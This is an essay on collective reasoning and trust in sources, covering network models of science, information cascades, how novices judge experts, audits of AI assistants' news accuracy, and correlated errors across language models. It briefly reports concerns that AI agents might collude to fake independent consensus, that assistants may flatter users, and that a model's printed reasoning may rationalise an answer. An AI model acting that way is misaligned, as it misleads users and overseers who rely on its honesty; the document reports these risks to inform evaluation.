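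Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to advise people to exchange less data precisely when good data are scarce. They would prefer that a community set a standard for how much data it needs before it drops a theory, or that some members keep testing the option that looks worse. Either way, everybody can still use all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the complete network did better than the ring when members regularly tried the option they did not favour. Connected networks also did better in a model by Bennett Holman and Bruner in which some members only wanted to sway the others.

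The need for transient diversity remains despite these changes, and Rosenstock and colleagues found it in all the models they discuss. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that slow habits, noisy communication and sparse networks all improve a group's solutions by keeping more of them under consideration for a while. So an organiser should first check that somebody is still testing the alternative, and then consider the number of connections.

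### Sharing results or only conclusions

Zollman's doctors exchange data, but people often see only what others have decided, and then sharing can do damage even if everybody reasons perfectly. Zollman (2025) illustrates this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn draws three marbles in private and announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people say "red", and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel the fourth person's own evidence. The second announcement tips the balance slightly towards red. She learns very little from the third, since that person would have said "red" after almost any draw. So she says "red" as well, and everyone after her does the same.

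Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred announcements may rest on the marbles of two or three people, and they may all be wrong. In laboratory versions, participants sometimes ignored the earlier announcements and went by their own draw, which helped those who came later. If people showed their marbles, everyone could count them all and the problem would vanish. A committee can do much the same by circulating the evidence behind each member's view before the views themselves.

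### Choosing between speed and reliability

How long a group should keep a question open depends on how much harm delay would do and how easily the group could undo a mistake. During an epidemic, a hospital should pool its results at once and use the leading treatment, provided it keeps testing another. A body writing a guideline for the next twenty years can wait for a second, independent batch of data, and has reason to, since few people will collect evidence on the rejected treatment once the guideline is out.

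The models suggest some signs that a group has agreed too early:

- Nobody is still collecting evidence on the option that the group rejected.
- Most members changed their minds after the same one or two results.
- When asked for their reasons, members cite one another's conclusions.

When a disagreement will never end, by contrast, results keep arriving and both sides can see them, but nobody has changed position for a long time, or each side has stopped reading the other's work. Members can't name a result that would change their minds. Such disagreement also does harm, as when patients go on receiving the worse drug while doctors argue. Wu and O'Connor, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), warn that the mechanisms that create diversity can do harm when a community fails to agree swiftly on a successful theory.

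Before the results come in, a group can guard against both failures by writing down how much evidence it will require to drop an option and what result would decide the question.

### Adding an AI source that everyone can consult

No published study appears to have added an AI source to Zollman's two-drug network. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them, but they study what the community learns in the long run, and people in their model don't choose between options to test. The closest work on the search for better methods is a simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026).

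Each of the 100 simulated researchers has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of one decision depends on several others, so a change that helps one researcher may hurt another. In each round, a researcher may copy her most successful contact. If she doesn't, she either tries changing one decision within her own expertise or asks the AI system, which can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. It gives everyone the same answer, based on the choices of whoever is currently doing best. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their results.

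The AI system reduced transient diversity by 25% on average. Its substantial early gains lasted only under narrow conditions, when the ten decisions were largely separable from the other ten, and researchers used the system moderately and could explore only a few decisions themselves. Communities with broad expertise often ended up worse off than without the system, because they settled too early on a fairly good strategy and spent rounds on advice that did not fit their circumstances instead of exploring. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) saw a similar reversal in models retrained on their own output, where a single model did best at first but several different ones did better later.

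Fazelpour and colleagues tried two changes to the design. When the system picked its advice at random from the top tenth of researchers, it helped only if the problem was easy to divide. When it showed each researcher the single change that would help her most, the community gained in a much wider range of cases and kept its diversity at low rates of use. The second design assumes a system that has information on everyone's situation and can calculate the best next step, which the paper describes as highly idealised.

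The simulation favours AI advice in another way, because the researchers in it, like Hong and Page's solvers, always recognise an improvement. But it also puts AI advice at a disadvantage by limiting the uniform system to what members of the community have already found.

An earlier simulation by the same team and a colleague suggests a less demanding safeguard, which is to give only some members access to a personalised AI system. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, included a mixed community where only half the members had access. When the simulated researchers used the system often, in place of learning from colleagues, the mixed community did better than communities where everyone or no one had access. When they used it sparingly, in place of exploring on their own, full access worked best, with the mixed community close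 behind.

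## Trusting sources, and judging whether an AI system deserves trust

The simulated researchers who asked an AI system for advice could always tell whether a change improved their results. Real people usually have to decide whether to trust a source long before they find out whether it was right, and often they never find out.

### Why dependence on others is rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. This reliance on others for beliefs one cannot check oneself is called epistemic dependence.

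Hardwig argues that beliefs based on an expert's word can be rational. A patient has good reasons to believe a diagnosis if she has good reasons to believe that her cardiologist has good reasons for it, even if she has not examined the evidence, could not learn to examine it and would not understand it if she saw it. If beliefs of this kind were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. If the patient relied only on her own thinking, her beliefs would be cruder and less tested than the experts' beliefs. She can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then she depends on them too.

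A chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably pass on information that others have already justified, without having reasons for it themselves. On this view, a user who trusts a chatbot is really trusting the people whose work it draws on, and the answer may not name them. This description fits a model that summarises published work better than it fits a system that runs a calculation or an experiment, because such a system produces new evidence for others to inspect.

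Hardwig shows that people must trust experts but says little about which ones. He admits that a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions often faces an excruciating practical problem.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice with no usable opinions of her own about a subject can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He discusses five kinds of evidence she could use.

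1. The experts' arguments. A novice can seldom judge technical premises, but she can watch a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, that is some sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and professional accreditation.
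4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations funded, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded.
5. Track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of who is an expert. Even a novice who can't answer technical questions can use them, because many claims that only an expert can judge at first become easy to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will know. A car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can see whether it runs after the repair. Lucky guesses can't explain a long record of success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines.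 Once a novice has verified a few experts, those experts can vouch for others.

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Some of the tests also require part of the expertise the novice lacks. She must be able to tell an answer from a confident evasion to notice that one side has answered an objection.

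### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman used Bayes's rule to show when novices go wrong by counting how many experts agree, though agreement seems like the easiest evidence for them to use.

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. A novice who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false should become 80% confident in it when this expert endorses it. If a second expert with the same record has investigated independently and also endorses the claim, the novice's confidence should rise to 94%, but it should stay at 80% if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says.

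Even if the second expert repeats only 40% of the first expert's claims, his agreement adds nothing if he picks them without regard to whether they are true. His agreement is evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong. If a colleague checks her reasoning and endorses 90% of her true claims but only half of her false ones, the colleague's agreement raises the novice's confidence to 88%.

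In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads a stack of identical newspapers and grows more certain of the headline with each copy. But Nguyen adds that David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have challenged the idea that dependent agreement never counts. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons for choosing the specialists they trust. Goldman's calculation can accommodate much of this objection. If scientists would have refused to follow specialists whose work was poor, their agreement is more likely when the claim is true, so it adds some evidence.

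### Missing voices and distrusted voices

A person can apply all these tests sensibly and still go wrong because of her community. Nguyen distinguishes two ways this happens.

In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. C. Thi Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in the New York art world but might not notice his own country sliding into fascism, even though his friends had told him nothing false.

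Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of American conservative media, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh. In their analysis, Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views to his listeners in ways that discredited anyone who held them. Listeners then already had a reason to dismiss any opponents they met later.

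Exposure to the missing information remedies a bubble. In an echo chamber, exposure may make things worse, because members take contrary evidence as confirming what they heard about outsiders. Nguyen thinks that leaving an echo chamber may require a person to rebuild her beliefs from the ground up, including her beliefs about whom to trust. A community can have both problems at once.

An assistant that answers from three documents when thirty are relevant puts its user in a bubble, and links to the other documents would help. More links will not help a user who believes that every newspaper lies and only the assistant is honest, or one who believes that every AI answer is corporate propaganda.

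### The five tests applied to an AI system

A user can still check an argument she understands, whether a person or a model produced it. But she can no longer infer expertise from fluent writing, because models also write fluently about subjects they get wrong. Marchal and colleagues report that current models can sound coherent and authoritative even when they invent facts. The reasoning a model shows may also be a plausible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. In research that Marchal and colleagues cite, some people relied too heavily on a system merely because it offered an explanation.

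A human expert's hesitation is often a useful clue that they are unsure. Marchal and colleagues cite several studies in which models tended to be overconfident and misjudged the limits of their own knowledge. Those studies date from 2020 to 2023, so they show that a model's confident tone can mislead, but not how much it misleads in current systems.

An assistant may combine a dozen sources into one paragraph. The reader then cannot see whether the sources disagreed, or whether most of them rewrote the same press release. Asking a second assistant may not help, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

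Automated accounts could make matters worse by simulating a consensus. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents might collude to produce material that seems to come from several independent sources. A false consensus can also form without any plan, as in their scenario where an agent preparing a market report picks up a fictional story about a company's imminent collapse from social media and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report further. Another system searching the web would find wide agreement that all came from one piece of fiction. These are scenarios, not documented cases, but Goldman's calculation applies directly, so a thousand accounts that would have repeated the story whether or not it was true add no evidence to the first.

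**Appraisals.** Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and independent audits serve roughly the same purpose for an AI system as a degree does for a person. Someone who passes a medical exam has probably also learned much that the exam did not cover, but nobody should assume the same of a model without checking. Marchal and colleagues say that most tests of factual accuracy use narrow questions from fixed collections and so reveal little about how a system handles changing information. A developer can also replace the model behind a familiar product name, and the old appraisal then concerns a system that people no longer use.

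A model earns nothing from its answers, so the financial interests to examine are its developer's. Marchal and colleagues point out that a business that depends on keeping users has a reason to build systems that please them now, even when this harms their long-term interests. One likely result is flattery. An expert witness is paid by one side in a single trial, and the other side can call its own expert. A developer's incentive, however, affects every answer its assistant gives, so users cannot detect it by comparing those answers with one another.

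Checking track records works better for AI systems than for people, because an institution can put 500 old questions to an assistant in an afternoon but can't make two expert witnesses answer that many. It should choose questions whose answers are new or unpublished, since a model may have seen published ones in training. Goldman thinks a novice may trust a verified expert's students because she can pass on her skill to them, but a good record for one model version does not guarantee the next, so the institution also has to test each new version.

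### How often AI assistants misreported the news

The broadest published record of this kind for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages about current affairs. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

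EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. With minor faults included, 81% had some problem. The 45% counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not the share of false answers, though many readers of the headline may have taken it that way.

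The average also combines very different results from the four products. Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, reports significant issues in 76% of answers from Gemini, 37% from Copilot, 36% from ChatGPT and 30% from Perplexity. If the four gave equal numbers of answers, the average without Gemini would be about 34%. Most of the gap came from sourcing, where the EBU found significant issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the others.

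The assistants declined to answer in less than 1% of cases. When testers from Radio France asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, one assistant answered that it was Francis, although he had died and his successor had been in office for weeks. A person who had been out of touch might have warned that their answer could be out of date.

The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. The 37% apparently covers only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45%. No further round seems to be public yet. Developers have since replaced these models, so the 2025 figures are no substitute for testing today's products.

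Goldman's question about interests also applies to this study. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they used the results to launch a campaign about how AI companies treat their content. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and outsiders can easily confirm many of the errors, but judging whether an issue is "significant" leaves more room for bias. The figures also don't show how often a search results page or a hurried human summary would have failed by the same standard.

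The errors reach a growing audience. The EBU cites a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news readers, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get news. In separate BBC research, many people said they trusted the assistants to be accurate. The EBU's media director also fears the opposite reaction. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* quotes his warning that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The study did not test this opinion.

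### Conditions for a trustworthy AI source

A developer could make some of the failed tests work again by changing what its system shows users. Marchal and colleagues propose three properties that a trustworthy system needs, and an infrastructure for provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on.

- Competence: the system performs well in the particular field where people will use it. It distinguishes established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and can explain why a debate exists. It recognises a scientific consensus even when a fringe disputes it loudly. Its knowledge also stays consistent as facts change, so that a system that learns of a new pope revises what it says about the church's positions.
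- Falsifiability: others can find out if the system is wrong. On request, it shows its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would overturn its conclusion. This account has to match how the system actually reached its answer.
- Honest conduct: the system avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its claims when evidence goes against them. The authors judge this by behaviour and leave open whether a machine can have beliefs.
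- Provenance: cryptographic credentials identify an AI agent, its owner and the model version it runs on. Signed records show who made a piece of content and with what tools, and agents log what they asked one another.

Falsifiability matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because it gives her something to check when she lacks the expertise to judge the answer itself. It is also the hardest to achieve. The paper acknowledges that a model's printed reasoning may be a rationalisation, and that methods for inspecting its internal workings may not scale to the largest models. Detailed explanations also take effort to read, so some users will ignore them, and others will trust the system more without reading them.

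Provenance shows who produced a claim but not whether the claim is true. It could still help expose a simulated consensus if a thousand posts carried credentials from the same operator. But if only some companies adopt provenance labels, people could use a missing label to cast doubt on a genuine photograph or report. Records of authorship could also help governments or companies watch people.

Marchal and colleagues suggest that users might eventually choose from a "marketplace of epistemic models" with different priorities, given clear labels and independent tests. Nguyen points out that someone who picks his advisers because they favour the Paleo diet learns nothing when they all recommend it, even if each reached that view independently. Someone who picks an assistant because it shares her outlook has the same problem, and accurate labels would make such an assistant easier to find.

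The authors also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, but they propose no figures. Until someone sets limits, an institution has to choose its own and test against them.

### A checking procedure for an institution

To find out whether its staff can rely on an AI assistant for background research, a public agency can patiently read a few hundred of the assistant's answers.

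An organisation testing an AI system should start by drawing a random sample of questions its staff have actually asked, and note the date and the model version. Two subject experts who had no part in buying the product should grade each answer, without seeing each other's grades. The faults that the EBU's journalists looked for make a reasonable marking scheme, provided the graders record major and minor faults separately. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. If 5 of 50 answers contain a major error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. If 20 of 200 do, the range narrows to about 7% to 15%. Rare questions with serious consequences need a separate sample, because a random one will contain too few of them.

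Next, the grader traces the citations for each important claim, checking whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and where it got its information. An answer about a drug shortage might cite six articles, of which four rewrite one press release and a fifth quotes one of those four. The claim then has two origins. The grader should record both the number of citations and the number of origins, because a reader of the answer sees only the six citations.

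The agency can compare confidence with accuracy more easily if it asks the assistant to attach a probability to each answer. If that isn't possible, graders can sort the answers by how certain the wording sounds, before they know which ones are right. The results for 200 answers might look like this.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
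| About 75% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| About 50% | 30 | 16 | 53% |

In this invented case, the assistant's stated confidence is roughly accurate except when it is highest. One in five of its most confident answers is wrong, and staff are least likely to check those. The agency should also look at how much the stated confidence varies between answers. The assistant was right 74% of the time overall, so if it had attached "74%" to every answer, its confidence would have matched its accuracy perfectly without helping anyone decide which answers to check.

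Finally, the agency has to examine how staff respond to the answers. After telling them about the exercise, it can mix answers with known errors among correct ones and count how many of each kind they accept. Suppose one department accepts 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, while another accepts 10% and 9%. The first trusts the assistant too much and the second hardly trusts it at all, but in both, a staff member's approval gives a manager almost no evidence that an answer is right. The same is true of the expert who repeats a colleague's claims without regard to their truth. If a department accepted 90% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones, its approval would be useful evidence.

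Staff who trust the assistant too much may trust it less after practicing on answers that they later learn were wrong. For staff who distrust everything it says, the remedy depends on the reason. If they have never seen the assistant's record, the agency can show them the graded sample. If they think the people who ran the test wanted the assistant to succeed, the sample won't persuade them, and the agency would do better to let them choose the questions and graders for the next test.

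## Counting how many independent judgments AI systems give

An institution that tests several assistants will usually pick the most accurate one. If other institutions run the same tests and pick the same assistant, each gets better advice, but they all make mistakes on the same cases. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that fail on the same cases.

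### A better algorithm that leaves its users worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator to rank them or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

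Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. We use the Mallows model, a standard model of rankings in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely. The expected value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
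|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both choose it, and each ends up with 1.236 instead of the 1.241 that two human evaluators would have given them. The loss comes from sharing one list. If the algorithm wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms pass her over, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% with two humans.

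The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one two-firm case and a difference between 0.551 and 0.552 in a three-firm case. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking causes no loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version, firms choosing selfishly always get at least half the value they could get by coordinating. They assumed that no candidate has negative value and that the advice orders any two candidates correctly more often than not. Without the second assumption, the loss has no limit.

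Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some objections. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human evaluators also make correlated errors, for example by overrating attractive candidates, and that a firm can profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm misses. They also simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which every firm used the average of all the firms' separate estimates. This shared ranking did better than both a single ordinary algorithm and a system where each firm relied on its own estimate. The result supports pooling, but somebody still has to produce the separate estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that one vendor would find it worthwhile to produce them all.

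### A panel that consults one AI system

The same trade-off arises when people estimate a quantity instead of hiring. Suppose 100 people each make an estimate, with independent errors of variance 100 and no overall bias. The variance of their average is 100/100 = 1. An AI system gives everyone the same answer, with an error variance of 25, so it is much more accurate than any one person.

If each member averages her own estimate with the AI's, she becomes more accurate, and her error variance falls from 100 to (100 + 25)/4 = 31.25. But the panel becomes much less accurate, because its average now gives half its weight to the AI's answer. Its error variance rises from 1 to (1 + 25)/4 = 6.5.

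Now suppose the members also share an error of variance 10, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. Averaging over 100 people doesn't reduce this error, so the panel starts with a variance of 11. With the AI's help, this falls to (11 + 25)/4 = 9. In general, a panel that gives the AI half the weight becomes more accurate if the variance of its own average is more than a third of the AI's. The AI therefore helps small panels and panels with shared errors but makes large, independent panels less accurate.

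This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the humans' shared error. If the AI learned from the same newspaper, it may make the same error.

| | One member alone | One member with AI | Panel alone | Panel with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human errors | 100 | 31.25 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Humans share an error of variance 10 | 110 | 33.75 | 11 | 9 |
| The AI's error also correlates with it at 0.5 | 110 | 37.7 | 11 | 13 |

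The panel is worse off again in the last row. A correlation of about 0.25 is enough to cancel the gain. How to weight the two kinds of estimate is a separate problem, but choosing sensible weights requires knowing more than how accurate the AI is.

### How often models make the same mistake

Consulting several AI systems would help if they erred on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs.

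Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

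Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer that other strong models also tend to choose.

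The résumé ratings show what this could mean for applicants. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3% would get no interview. In a simulation where the firms instead ranked applicants with randomly chosen models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, firms hired the best people, as judged by human ratings, when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety.

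Later studies find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Correlated errors are probably not the only reason the vote was less accurate than the best model. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one even if their errors are independent, as with the able judge and her two less able colleagues.

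Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty of those would be worth fewer than two. Mixing five similarly accurate models cut the error by 6.6% compared with asking each of them repeatedly, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The study tested small, openly available models, and the figures may differ for the largest commercial ones.

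### Whether the shared errors reach human forecasters

Models' errors can correlate without affecting people's judgments, if people ignore the models or correct for the errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for an effect among users of Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

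That figure is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters knew nothing and named random numbers between 40% and 60%, and half the events happened, both would be about 50 points too low on those events and about 50 points too high on the rest. Their errors would correlate at about 0.99 even though they shared no bias. Averaging the three models still helps little because their errors are so correlated. By the formula for correlated judges, the three count for about 1.2 independent forecasters.

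To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once the analysis accounted for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

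This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The "after" forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people can have been using chatbots regularly, and the models used for comparison came out later. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, because the crowd's Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161.

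Spiro also compared errors by subject. The models overestimated probabilities in largely the same subjects as people had before ChatGPT. In technology, both overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. With only five subject categories, this overlap could be chance, but it is what one would expect if models learn common human mistakes from human writing. The last row of the panel table shows the case where the AI shares people's mistakes, and consulting it makes the group's average worse.

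### What counts as independent

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine whether models are judged to agree too much. The paper reanalyses data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

Variation in question difficulty causes much of the trouble in counting independent judgments. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty. Each model is wrong on 40% of the whole test, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 16% of questions. In fact both are wrong on 28%, and their errors correlate at 0.51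 across the test.

Jo and colleagues adjusted the baseline for difficulty using item response theory, a method that designers of school tests use to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option also counted as "difficult". Much of the apparent excess agreement on both leaderboards then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

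They also found that the result depends on which models are in the sample. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation disappeared, even though related models should resemble one another. If all the models in a sample miss a question, the method attributes their errors to the question's difficulty, so it can fail to detect that the models are similar. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

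*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided part of this problem by measuring difficulty without using the models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their disagreement was the measure of difficulty. The models' majority vote matched the human majority 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty would have reached about 94%. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided difficulty into finer levels. By the formula for correlated judges, the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

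That is good evidence that shared difficulty doesn't explain everything, though questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The human majority can also be wrong, in which case a model that correctly disagrees with it is marked wrong.

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to do three things:

1. Choose a varied set of models and questions, and justify in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as expected.
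2. Repeat the analysis with every baseline that seems reasonable. A conclusion that survives all of them is defensible.
3. If the results differ, look for the reason. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched who had built them better than what subjects they were good at, which points to some real monoculture. On HELM, the researchers could not tell.

The right baseline also depends on what the evaluator needs to know. Someone deciding whether to pay for a second model should not adjust for question difficulty, because a second model that fails on the same hard questions as the first is of little help, whatever the cause. The evaluator should adjust for difficulty when the goal is to learn whether different training would make models fail less alike.

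### Training models to fail separately

Developers could also try to build models that fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this mathematically for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as "grant the loan" and "refuse". They measure the chance that all the programs get the same case wrong, which is what matters to an applicant who needs only one bank to approve the loan.

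The simplest method is to train each program on its own independent data. If three such programs each have a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant, the chance that all three misjudge her is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Collecting three datasets is expensive, though, so Cohen and colleagues asked what developers can achieve with one.

Whether retraining can fix an error depends on what caused it. Training usually involves some random choices, and if those caused the error, training again with new ones can fix it. This works reliably for "replicable" methods, which almost always produce the same program from different samples when the random choices stay the same. But if the data caused the error, retraining on the same data does not help. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group,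 and every program trained on it may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more data can reduce this kind of joint failure.

The theorems do not cover language models. Still, the finding that thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent judgments suggests that randomness in how a model answers does little to offset errors it acquired in training.

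### Estimating what a second or third model adds

An institution can measure how much another model helps on the questions the institution handles, without settling the dispute about baselines. It needs a few hundred such questions with known answers, as it would to test a single assistant, and should give them to each model without showing it the other models' answers.

**Compare errors.** Agreement alone can mislead, because models also agree when they are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) puts five models at about 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation appears to use the models' responses rather than their errors, so it may understate how much they add. The evaluator should mark each answer right or wrong and then compute the correlation for each pair. If a and b are the two error rates,

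correlation = (share both wrong − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose model A gets 80 of 400 questions wrong, model B gets 100 wrong, and both are wrong on 60. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 20. The correlation between their errors is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.173, or about 0.58, so the two models count as about 1.3 independent judges.

**A second model's usefulness can be measured by counting the errors that disagreement exposes.** A second model is often more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting, since two models that disagree can't form a majority. Suppose A and B gave the same wrong answer on 45 of the 60 questions they both got wrong. They then disagree on 75 questions: 40 where only B is wrong, 20 where only A is wrong, and 15 where both are wrong in different ways. A person who checks A's answers to those 75 questions finds 35 of its 80 errors.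 Checking 75 of A's answers at random would find about 15. Model C can be added in the same way.

| Models | Answers to check | A's errors found | A's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A and B | 75 | 35 | 45 |
| A, B and C | 105 | 45 | 35 |

In this invented case, C leads to 30 more checks and finds 10 more errors, which may or may not justify its price. The estimates are also rough because the sample contains only 80 errors. The true share of errors that B exposes could plausibly be between 33% and 55%.

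*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors correlate, a less accurate model from another developer is worth trying, because it may expose more of the first model's mistakes than a similar model would. An institution that tries many combinations should test the winner on new questions, because the best of twenty will have scored well partly by luck.

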